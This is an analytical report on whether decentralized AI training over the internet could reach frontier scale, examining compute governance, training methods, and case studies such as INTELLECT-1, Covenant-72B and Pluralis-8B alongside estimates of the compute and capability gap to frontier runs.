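# Whether Decentralized Training Could Reach Frontier Scale

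## What the question asks and the background it needs

In decentralized training, computers in many places, usually with many owners, train a single AI model together over the public internet. The leading AI companies instead normally use tens of thousands of specialized chips in a large data center, joined by dedicated high-speed cables. Startups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have produced working models with decentralized training, though their runs have been far smaller than the leading companies' largest.

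People disagree about whether a decentralized training run could ever match the largest runs. A run's size is usually measured by how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In late 2026 the largest known runs take about 10^27 FLOP, and "frontier scale" means that amount. The figure rises every year.

### Why the answer matters

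Much of the interest in this question comes from people who want governments to be able to monitor or limit AI development. Anyone can copy software and data, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, house and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) builds a general case on this fact: compute, the field's word for computing power, is easy to detect and count, it can be withheld, and very few firms can produce the best chips. One of its examples is an Amazon machine with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, so the building that holds it would be hard to hide. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that decentralized training might make compute harder to detect if it became more viable.

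Later proposals rely on the same fact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit training compute, and it calls verification practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that such plans restrict training rather than the use of finished models because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Barnett adds that limits on training work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and any model that developers can train below the limit is harmless. Decentralized training threatens the first condition because the total hardware would stay large, but each piece of it could be small enough to escape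 monitoring.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and asked how small a facility must be before each kind of enforcement stops working. Satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. As facilities shrink, finding hidden hardware is the first enforcement task to become intractable. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors would like to exempt small clusters as unusable for a large training run, but that this exemption fails if owners can combine them.

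As countermeasures, Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, doubt that traffic would always reveal a training run. In one decentralized run, the machines synchronized only every 38 minutes, and participants could vary the interval to hide the pattern.

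Supporters of decentralized training see much the same possibility and welcome it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes control over compute as a bottleneck that a decentralized protocol "attacks", so that networks of smaller actors could train capable models. Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralization is good overall, but the possible benefits they list include a counterweight to concentrated power and training on private data that never leaves its owner's machines.

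Other researchers think these fears are overstated. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could deliver frontier amounts of compute, even across several locations, so the list of parties to watch is short. This is a good reply to the worry that a company will scatter its own chips, but a weaker one to the worry that thousands of separate owners will pool theirs, unless one can also show that the pool would be too small or too slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by contrast, warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Most of the disagreement is about whether it will, and settling that takes some knowledge of how training works.

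### How a model learns, and why the chips must keep talking

A language model is a very large formula. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and training sets their values. The training text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then compares the prediction with the actual next token and computes, for each parameter, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The gradient is the list of these slopes. A gradient step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

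A gradient computed from a single sentence is unreliable, so developers average gradients over a large group of examples, called a batch, before each step. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. That comes to about 235,000 steps.

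Training steps have to happen in sequence, because each starts from the parameters that the last one produced. But the batch within each step is easy to divide, so a thousand chips can each process a thousandth of it at the same time. Each chip then has a gradient for only its own share, while the update requires the average over all the shares. If each chip applied its own gradient, their copies of the model would diverge. The chips therefore exchange their gradients at the end of each step, which is called synchronization, so that they all make the same update.

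Synchronization requires sending a lot of data because a gradient contains one number for every parameter, however little text the chip has processed. The cables inside a data center can carry that much, but the exchange is impractical over a home connection without some change of method. Epoch AI found that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for DeepSeek v3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

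Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, accounts for that result. Latency is a separate problem because even a small message takes some time to arrive. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that each connection along the route adds a fixed delay and that light travels through glass fiber at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

### How to measure a run

A short rule gives the compute that a run needs:

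C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers from Google DeepMind, shows where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is 2 operations per parameter per token. Working backward from the error adds 4 more, because it takes two calculations of the same size. One finds how the error changes with a layer's parameters, and the other finds how it changes with the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculations.

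Prime Intellect, for example, trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The rule is an approximation that leaves out attention, the operation by which a model compares each token with the others in the passage. This omission matters only when passages are very long. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them N should include only the parameters that a token uses.

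Compute also equals speed multiplied by time, as the research group EleutherAI notes. The relevant speed is what the chips achieve in practice, which is well below the maximum on the specification sheet. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, uses the example of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. About 18,800 of Google's AI chips, running at half their maximum speed, would finish in about 17 days. A single chip of that kind would need almost 900 years. Training a large model therefore requires many machines, and the practical issue is how to divide the work among them.

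### Two ways to divide the work

The arrangement described above is called data parallelism. Each node holds a complete copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch, and combines its gradient with everyone else's. A node is one participant's unit of hardware, which may be a single graphics card or a whole cluster. The method is simple and tolerates the loss of a participant fairly well, since the others still have the entire model. But every node needs enough memory for the full model, and the messages nodes exchange grow with the number of parameters.

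Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself. A large model processes text through a sequence of layers, and each node holds only some of them. The first node runs its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second, which runs the next layers, and so on. After the last layer, the error signal travels back along the chain. A node can therefore help train a model too large for its own memory. The nodes exchange activations rather than gradients for the whole model, so their messages can be much smaller.

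With a single batch in the pipeline, the first node works at the start and end of each step and is idle in between. Engineers reduce the idle time by splitting the batch into small pieces and feeding them in one after another, so that several nodes work at once. Training over the internet also slows each step, because the activations must cross a slow link in both directions at every boundary between nodes before the step can finish.

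The two methods can be combined. A participant with a cluster can split one copy of the model across its chips, using fast local cables, and the cluster can then exchange gradients with other clusters as if it were one large machine.

Most decentralized projects use data parallelism and reduce its traffic with three techniques. The first is to exchange updates less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each node started from the same parameters, took 500 steps alone on its own data, and recorded how far every parameter had moved. The nodes averaged these movements, used the average to update the shared model, and repeated the process, which took 500 times less communication than exchanging at every step. On a model of 150 million parameters, eight nodes did slightly better than ordinary training with the same compute, but the largest model tested had only 400 million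 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The second technique, quantization, stores the numbers in each message less precisely. Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the message to a quarter of its size. The third, sparsification, sends only some of the numbers, typically the largest changes, and a node can save the rest to add to a later message. These reductions multiply, so 500-step intervals and 8-bit numbers together reduce traffic 2,000-fold. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) combines infrequent exchange with heavy compression in a method called SparseLoCo. A later run used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet.

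### Three questions in one

"Could decentralized training reach frontier scale?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

It can be a technical question about whether machines, if they were available and their owners willing, could train a frontier-size model over internet links in a reasonable time and without wasting most of their computation. Demonstration runs help answer this. *Covenant-72B* (2026), which describes a 72-billion-parameter run, reports results broadly competitive with those of centrally trained models of similar scale, even though anyone could join and participants came and went. This is evidence that the methods work at that size, but it has almost no bearing on whether anyone could assemble the hardware for a run a thousand times larger.

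Whether a project could get enough hardware and money is a separate question. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute but do not reduce the amount they need. A project must still find the chips, persuade or pay their owners to provide them, and keep the chips running for months. Even if many chips sit idle around the world, a project may not be able to obtain them.

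Then there is timing. The frontier moves while a challenger prepares. Epoch AI put the recent growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a project that spent two years gathering enough hardware for today's largest run would find the frontier 25 times further on. A decentralized run might reach 10^27 FLOP one day and still be nowhere near the largest runs of its time. (It might also be dangerous without being near them, which is a separate issue and bears on where the law should set compute thresholds.)

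The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to monitor AI. If slow links are the only obstacle, a better algorithm could remove it with little warning, but if the obstacle is hardware, regulators can watch who is buying and renting chips. The following sections cover the technical question, then hardware and funding, and then whether decentralized training can catch up while the frontier keeps advancing. First, though, we need to establish whose machines are taking part, because a network of gaming PCs faces very different limits from a network of rented data-center servers.

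## Telling volunteer swarms from pooled rented clusters and linked company data centers

Researchers use the word "decentralized" for very different training runs. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, has two case studies. Its example of "community-driven" decentralization is INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained on at most 112 H100 chips lent by companies and individuals. Its example of "organizational" decentralization is Llama 3, a model with up to 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), however, uses Llama 3 as an example of centralized training.

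Meta's 405-billion-parameter model counts as a product of decentralized training under the survey's labels, but Meta's run is not evidence of whether a few thousand strangers could train a model that large by pooling their machines.

### Five questions to ask about a run

The meaning of a claim about decentralized training depends on who owns the machines, how small a node can take part, who may join, what links carry the data, and who can stop the run.

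Ownership largely determines how a run can grow. A company that owns every machine can buy more, keep them all switched on and lay its own cables, while a project with many owners has to persuade or pay each of them. The smallest node a project accepts determines who can take part. If every participant must bring a server with eight data-center chips, a project open to anyone still excludes nearly everyone who has a computer.

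The rules on joining still matter because they show how much trust a project needs. Some organizers approve each participant in advance (whitelisting), while others run "permissionless" projects, in which software checks anyone who wants to join. The network links matter too, since a training method that works over dedicated fiber between two sites may fail over a home connection. Anyone who controls something essential to a run, such as the list of participants, the payments or the machines that combine everyone's updates, can stop it.

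Decentralized training runs are usually one of three kinds. In a volunteer swarm, individuals own most of the machines, which may be gaming PCs. In pooled rented clusters, each participant contributes at least one server of data-center chips, often rented. In linked company data centers, one developer connects its own large sites with fast dedicated links. Epoch AI, for instance, has discussed dividing a 10-gigawatt run among ten such sites. This third kind is closer to ordinary training spread over a larger area, because it has one owner and doesn't need the public internet.

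The table gives the answers for four runs and, for comparison, for linked company sites.

| | Linked company sites | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | One company | 30 sponsors | Approved participants | At least 70 participants | 176 outside operators, plus Pluralis |
| Smallest node | A large data center | Server with 8 H100s | Model sized for one data-center server | Server with 8 B200s | One graphics card with 24 GB of memory |
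| Who may join? | Nobody else | Approved sponsors | Approved participants | Anyone whose work passes automatic scoring | Anyone who meets the minimums, if there is room |
| Links | Dedicated fiber | Public internet | Public internet | Public internet and cloud storage | Public internet |
| Who can stop it? | The company | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Disputed | Pluralis |
| Closest kind | Linked company data centers | Pooled rented clusters | Pooled rented clusters | Pooled rented clusters | Volunteer swarm, with a large company share |

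### Runs on data-center servers

INTELLECT-1 ran for 42 days in October and November 2024. Each node was a server with eight H100s. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), the run began with 4 nodes and peaked at 14, in up to eight data centers on three continents. The 30 sponsors included the AI company Hugging Face, the research firm SemiAnalysis and many people who gave only an online handle. Individuals therefore took part, but with hardware that few people have at home. Nodes joined and left without much trouble until 4 of 12 disappeared at once, and the team chose to return to a saved copy of the model.

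The finished INTELLECT-1 model was respectable for its size and training data, though not outstanding. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a common benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing gets about 25%. Two older Meta models trained on the same number of tokens, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, scored 35.1% and 46.9% respectively. The chat version of INTELLECT-1 scored 49.9%, but it is weaker evidence for decentralized training because the team had improved it with outputs from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama.

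Nous Research then announced a larger run in *Democratizing AI*. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, would train on 20 trillion tokens over a network named Psyche, which the announcement said would let anyone take part. However, *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* specified that the company would whitelist the machines for the first phase. Software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, coordinated the run, but outsiders could not join without the company's approval.

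Consilience stopped far short of the plan, and the version that the Covenant team later tested had seen 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the target. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called the run a successful test of training over the internet and announced a move "from provability to performance" with other models. That is a fair account of what the run achieved, because the model itself was poor. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, while INTELLECT-1, a quarter of its size, scored 32.7% on the same version of the test. Nous deliberately left out the usual final phase of training on higher-quality text, which tends to raise benchmark scores, and this may partly explain the result. Still, ranking decentralized runs by parameter count would put Consilience well above INTELLECT-1, even though it was the worse model on this evidence.

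*Covenant-72B*, published in March 2026, describes a run that dropped the whitelist and let anyone register through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards useful computing work with its own cryptocurrency. The company Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained for about 20 minutes at a time, then uploaded a compressed update to cloud storage for the others to download.

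Because anyone could join, a participant might submit junk or copy someone else's work to collect the reward. A validator program therefore tested a sample of each round's updates by applying them to the model and checking whether its error on small batches of text went down. For each sampled update, it also compared the improvement on the text assigned to the participant who submitted it with the improvement on other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the participant received a negative score, because they had probably not done the assigned work.

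Each round used updates from at most 20 participants. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update per round and 16.9 had theirs used, so roughly three in ten updates went unused. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and the true number may be higher because an identity on the network can change owners. The team could not fully control how many participants turned up, and when there were too few, it extended the training schedule to reach the planned number of tokens.

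Participants could join the run without permission, but each was expected to have at least eight B200s, the Nvidia data-center chips that followed the H100 generation, so they needed a data-center server. Twenty servers with eight chips each hold 160 chips, and the average of 16.9 participants would have contributed about 135 at a time. The real figures were somewhat higher because some participants brought more than the minimum, but Meta used about a hundred times as many chips for Llama 3.

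The Covenant team compared its model with those from the two earlier internet runs and with two trained on conventional clusters: K2, from the open-research project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The prompts included no worked examples, so INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower than in its own report. All the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
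|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
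| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven benchmarks and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with fewer training tokens than either. This is good evidence that an open training run over the internet can produce a working model of this size. It is weaker evidence that distributing the training did not reduce the model's quality. *Covenant-72B* cautions that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", since the models differ in their data, tokenizers, training recipes and number of tokens. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the Covenant team had a newer collection of filtered web text. Better data could easily have offset some loss of quality from the training method.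 A proper control would be the same model trained on the same data in a single cluster, and the team mentions such comparisons only at small scale.

Open admission also did not settle who was in charge. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of the network. Dare alleged, among other things, that Steeves had suspended emissions, the newly issued cryptocurrency that pays for the work. Steeves denied having the power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. A run that attracts participants by paying them depends on whoever can stop the payments, and in this case the people involved disagreed about who that was.

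### A run on smaller machines

Pluralis Research set out to use the hardware that those three runs could not. Between May 14 and June 23, 2026, it trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Each machine held only a slice of the model, so one graphics card with 24 GB of memory was enough. A participant also needed 80 GB of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds.

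Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes from 176 operators. The run admitted about 60 at a time. Turnover was constant, with 669 joins, including repeat joins by returning nodes, and 607 departures over the 40 days. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the model's error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

The paper describes the contributors' hardware as mostly consumer graphics cards, and two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, accounted for 55% of the nodes. By late June, however, those cards made up only about 40% of the connected machines, and the most common model was the L40S, a data-center card. The median node also had 504 GB of system memory, many times what a gaming PC has, so many of the consumer cards were probably in servers rather than home computers. Pluralis-8B is the closest of the four runs to a volunteer swarm, but it provides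 little evidence about what home computers could do.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. The model had seven stages. The company alone ran the first and last, on 8 and 16 nodes, and kept four more nodes in each of the five middle stages. In total, it ran 44 nodes alongside about 60 from outside. During a stable stretch of the run, the first and last stages held 30% of the pooled computing power. If the company's other 20 nodes were as fast as the ones in those two stages, its total share was about 56%.

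Control was even more concentrated. A company-run service called the Authorizer decided which machines could enter, checked that they were running unmodified software and gave them short-lived credentials. Pluralis could expel a participant by not renewing its credentials. Contributors sent in their copies of the parameters, but only company nodes averaged them. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless but say it "was not decentralized", because it required specific Pluralis nodes. They hope to remove that dependence. So far, Pluralis-8B shows that strangers' machines can do much of the work under a company's supervision, but not that they can manage without it.

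Machines at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and machines at 404 of them never got in, mostly because the run was full. Pluralis could not simply raise the limit, because more nodes in a stage mean more traffic and a greater risk that their copies of the parameters drift apart. But the queue does not show that enough hardware for a frontier run was available. All the machines in the run, including the company's own, had a combined maximum speed of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second. On paper, that is the speed of about 40 H100s, while INTELLECT-1 had 112 H100s.

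To assess quality, Pluralis compared the run with a reference model that it trained in a single cluster. The reference model had slightly lower error throughout, but its run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison shows that using unreliable, scattered machines did little harm. It doesn't measure the harm from the methods for reducing communication, because both runs used them.

### How evidence for one kind of run ends up supporting another

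The number of nodes is probably the most misleading figure in this field. Pluralis-8B had 330 contributor nodes in total, while Covenant-72B combined the work of at most 20 participants at a time. Yet Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, roughly 15 times the 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP that Pluralis measured for its own run. A high participant count shows that a project is popular and that its software can handle many nodes, but not that the project has much computing power.

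Node counts are even less informative when the nodes were not doing pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes, but Epoch AI explains that the project was improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. In this method, many machines run the model to attempt problems, software scores the attempts, and a separate group of machines uses the scores to update the parameters. The machines that attempt the problems need new versions of the model from time to time, but they do not need to exchange gradients with one another, so this work is much easier to spread over 800 nodes than pretraining is. Similarly, Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents a model that Nous post-trained entirely on Psyche, starting from a model that had already been pretrained. The announcement also describes the Psyche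 nodes as "spread out through data centers" rather than as home computers.

Supporters can make a similar mistake with Covenant-72B, whose paper calls participation "fully democratized". The run demonstrated that unvetted participants can train a large model together, with software filtering out bad contributions. That is a real advance over INTELLECT-1, and it bears directly on whether pooled data-center servers could support a larger run. It provides very little evidence about gaming PCs, because none could take part.

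Jaghouar and colleagues point out that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and suggest that community-pooled AI training could eventually exceed any centralized facility. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract an enormous amount of hardware. But commercial operators with industrial sites now own much of that hardware, so Bitcoin is a better precedent for pooled clusters than for volunteers. Bitcoin miners also don't have to keep copies of a huge model in sync, so Bitcoin's growth doesn't show whether a training network of that size would work.

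Skeptics can also read too much into Pluralis-8B. Pluralis deliberately barred more powerful data-center chips to test the system under the hardest conditions, so the run's modest speed doesn't show the limit of what decentralized training can do. Avraham and colleagues see no technical barrier to admitting such chips. Pluralis could also expel any participant, but the argument over Bittensor suggests that this may not be possible in every run.

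Covenant-72B is a better starting point for frontier scale than Pluralis-8B because it got much further with far fewer participants. That choice also affects what regulators would have to look for, since participants could join Covenant-72B with as few as eight chips, about a thousandth of the number at the smallest sites that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably.

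## Measuring the gap between the largest decentralized runs and the frontier

Covenant-72B used more compute than any other decentralized run described so far, but the largest known company run used about 2,000 times as much. One can also measure the gap by speed, the amount of computation each side does per second, or by capability, expressed as the age of the company models that a decentralized model matches. The three measures give quite different impressions of the gap. The published figure for Covenant's speed also appears to be about ten times too high.

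### Total compute

The compute totals given earlier for Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10^23 FLOP) and Pluralis-8B (3.1 × 10^22 FLOP) are fairly reliable because the teams published the model size and the amount of training text.

Leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so outsiders have to estimate it. In an overview of its findings, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The newsletter series *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) relays a more recent New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Times drew on Epoch AI's estimates.

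OpenAI's disclosures are consistent with that figure. OpenAI said its largest training run ever, for Astra, used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip can reach about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and half that in 16-bit. At 30% of the maximum, 100,000 of them would take about 11 weeks to perform 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or 22 weeks in 16-bit. Both are plausible lengths for a training run, but OpenAI has not said how long training took, and an estimate half or twice as large would also be plausible.

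In its survey of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI calculates training compute fairly directly if a developer has disclosed the model's size and data, or its chips and training time. Otherwise, it often infers compute from benchmark scores, based on how scores rise with compute among models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

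Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so estimates of their compute depend heavily on what companies disclose about their hardware. For some models in the survey, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gives no estimate.

If the Astra estimate were wrong by a factor of five, the gap to Covenant-72B would be a factor of about 400 or 10,000 instead of 2,000. The lower figure is very unlikely, because Epoch AI has a better-supported estimate for Grok-3, an earlier xAI model. Epoch AI puts that run at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 1,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, and labels the estimate "high-precision". The higher figure is harder to rule out, since a company could have completed a larger run without announcing it. A factor of 1,000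 to 2,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap for pooled rented clusters, and it is more likely to be too low than too high.

Even the frontier of 2023 is some way off. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 44 times Covenant-72B's total.

The gap is far wider for volunteer swarms. Astra used about 32,000 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B. Pluralis itself may have supplied 56% of the compute for Pluralis-8B. If so, Astra used about 70,000 times as much as the outside contributors supplied.

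These figures cover only the final training run of each model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* points out that companies also use a lot of compute for experiments. It cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A decentralized project can avoid some of this cost by copying published methods, but it cannot copy methods that companies keep secret.

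### Speed

A slow network could in principle reach 10^27 FLOP by running long enough, but its speed determines whether it would finish while the result was still useful.

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the "effective throughput" of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s and that of a frontier data center, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about 300 times higher. The Fairwater figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at 30% of their maximum speed. It fits with a separate calculation in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025). Twenty runs of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a month require about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Lee assumed 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit is about twice as fast, which would raise the throughput to about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

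The figure for Covenant's network does not fit the run's own records. According to *Covenant-72B*, each participant took 30 training steps per round, and each step covered 192 passages of 2,048 tokens. A round took 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds to exchange updates, or 1,270 seconds in all. For a full round of 20 participants, that gives:

20 × 30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 236 million tokens per round

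236 million ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 186,000 tokens per second

186,000 × 6 × (72 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

This speed is about one-eleventh of Epoch AI's figure of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Counting all 24.4 participants active in an average round, including those whose work the run never used, raises it only to about 10^17 FLOP/s. At Epoch AI's figure, the participants would have finished each 20-minute training period in under two minutes and the whole run in about six days. At the pace the paper describes, with an average of 16.9 participants contributing, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 80 days.

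Epoch AI does not show how it reached its number, which may be the chips' maximum speed rather than the speed they achieved. An average of 24.4 active participants with eight B200s each makes about 195 chips, and a B200's maximum in 8-bit arithmetic is about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Multiplying the two gives 8.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. This is a guess, but if it is right, the article compared Covenant's theoretical maximum with a realistic speed for Fairwater.

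On the lower figure, Fairwater is about 3,700 times faster than Covenant's network. This ratio may overstate the gap between actual training runs, because a company can divide a site among several jobs. On the same assumptions, the 100,000 chips that trained Astra would run at about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 1,900 times Covenant's speed. That is close to the gap in total compute, as expected if both runs took roughly 80 days.

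Pluralis-8B processed 500 billion tokens in 40 days, an average of about 145,000 tokens per second. Covenant processed 186,000 per second, but its model is about eight times larger, so each token takes about eight times as much computation. Dividing Pluralis's measured total computation by the length of the run gives 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about a ninth of Covenant's rate. The same calculation for INTELLECT-1, which ran for 42 days, gives 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

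| Run | Total compute (FLOP) | Speed (FLOP/s) | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^15 | 3,500 years |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1,900 years |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^16 (full round) | 400 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 10^27 | About 1.5 × 10^20 (assumed) | 11 weeks |

A network would need about 36,000 participants with eight B200s each to reach 10^27 FLOP in 80 days at the speed each Covenant-72B participant achieved. This assumes that adding participants wastes none of their work. Covenant-72B used updates from at most 20 participants at a time.

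### Capability

On the benchmarks the Covenant team chose, its model did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. *Covenant-72B* came out in March 2026, so by this measure the decentralized model was two years and eight months behind.

That figure is fairly rough, because a different choice of benchmarks could easily shift the matching date. The team also made a chat version of its model, which beat Meta's chat version on 8 of 13 benchmarks. It did much better on competition mathematics (26.3% against 10.7%) and on following precise instructions (64.7% against 40.7%). But it did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0% against 63.2%), and on MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories (39.7% against 48.7%). The final tuning data included mathematics problems and instruction-following examples, which probably explains much of the lead in those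 areas.

LLaMA-2-70B was not a frontier model when it came out in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and GPT-4 was clearly better. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 25 times as much training compute. Covenant-72B is therefore more than two years and eight months behind the leading companies.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*), allows a more direct comparison with the frontier. In its December 2025 article, Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The scores may not be strictly comparable, because the index's method changed in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Still, the difference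 of almost 70 points is far larger than the two points between the leading models.

INTELLECT-1 compares much better with models that used similar compute. Epoch AI found that its estimated score was close to that of one such model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba released around the same time. The comparison is imperfect because Alibaba built that model for programming. But it suggests that INTELLECT-1 was weak mainly because the run was small, and that spreading the work over the internet reduced its performance comparatively little.

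### Why the capability gap and the compute gap differ

In March 2026, Covenant-72B was roughly a thousandfold behind Grok 4 in compute. Frontier compute has grown about fivefold a year, so that gap corresponds to a little over four years of growth. Yet the model Covenant-72B matched was less than three years old. This difference does not by itself show that decentralized developers are making up for their lack of compute with better methods.

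Most of the difference arises simply because LLaMA-2-70B was also a fairly small run. Training its 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, only 1.8 times Covenant's total. Covenant-72B matched it with less compute, but even this modest reduction cannot be attributed to decentralized training, because the two models also learned from different data.

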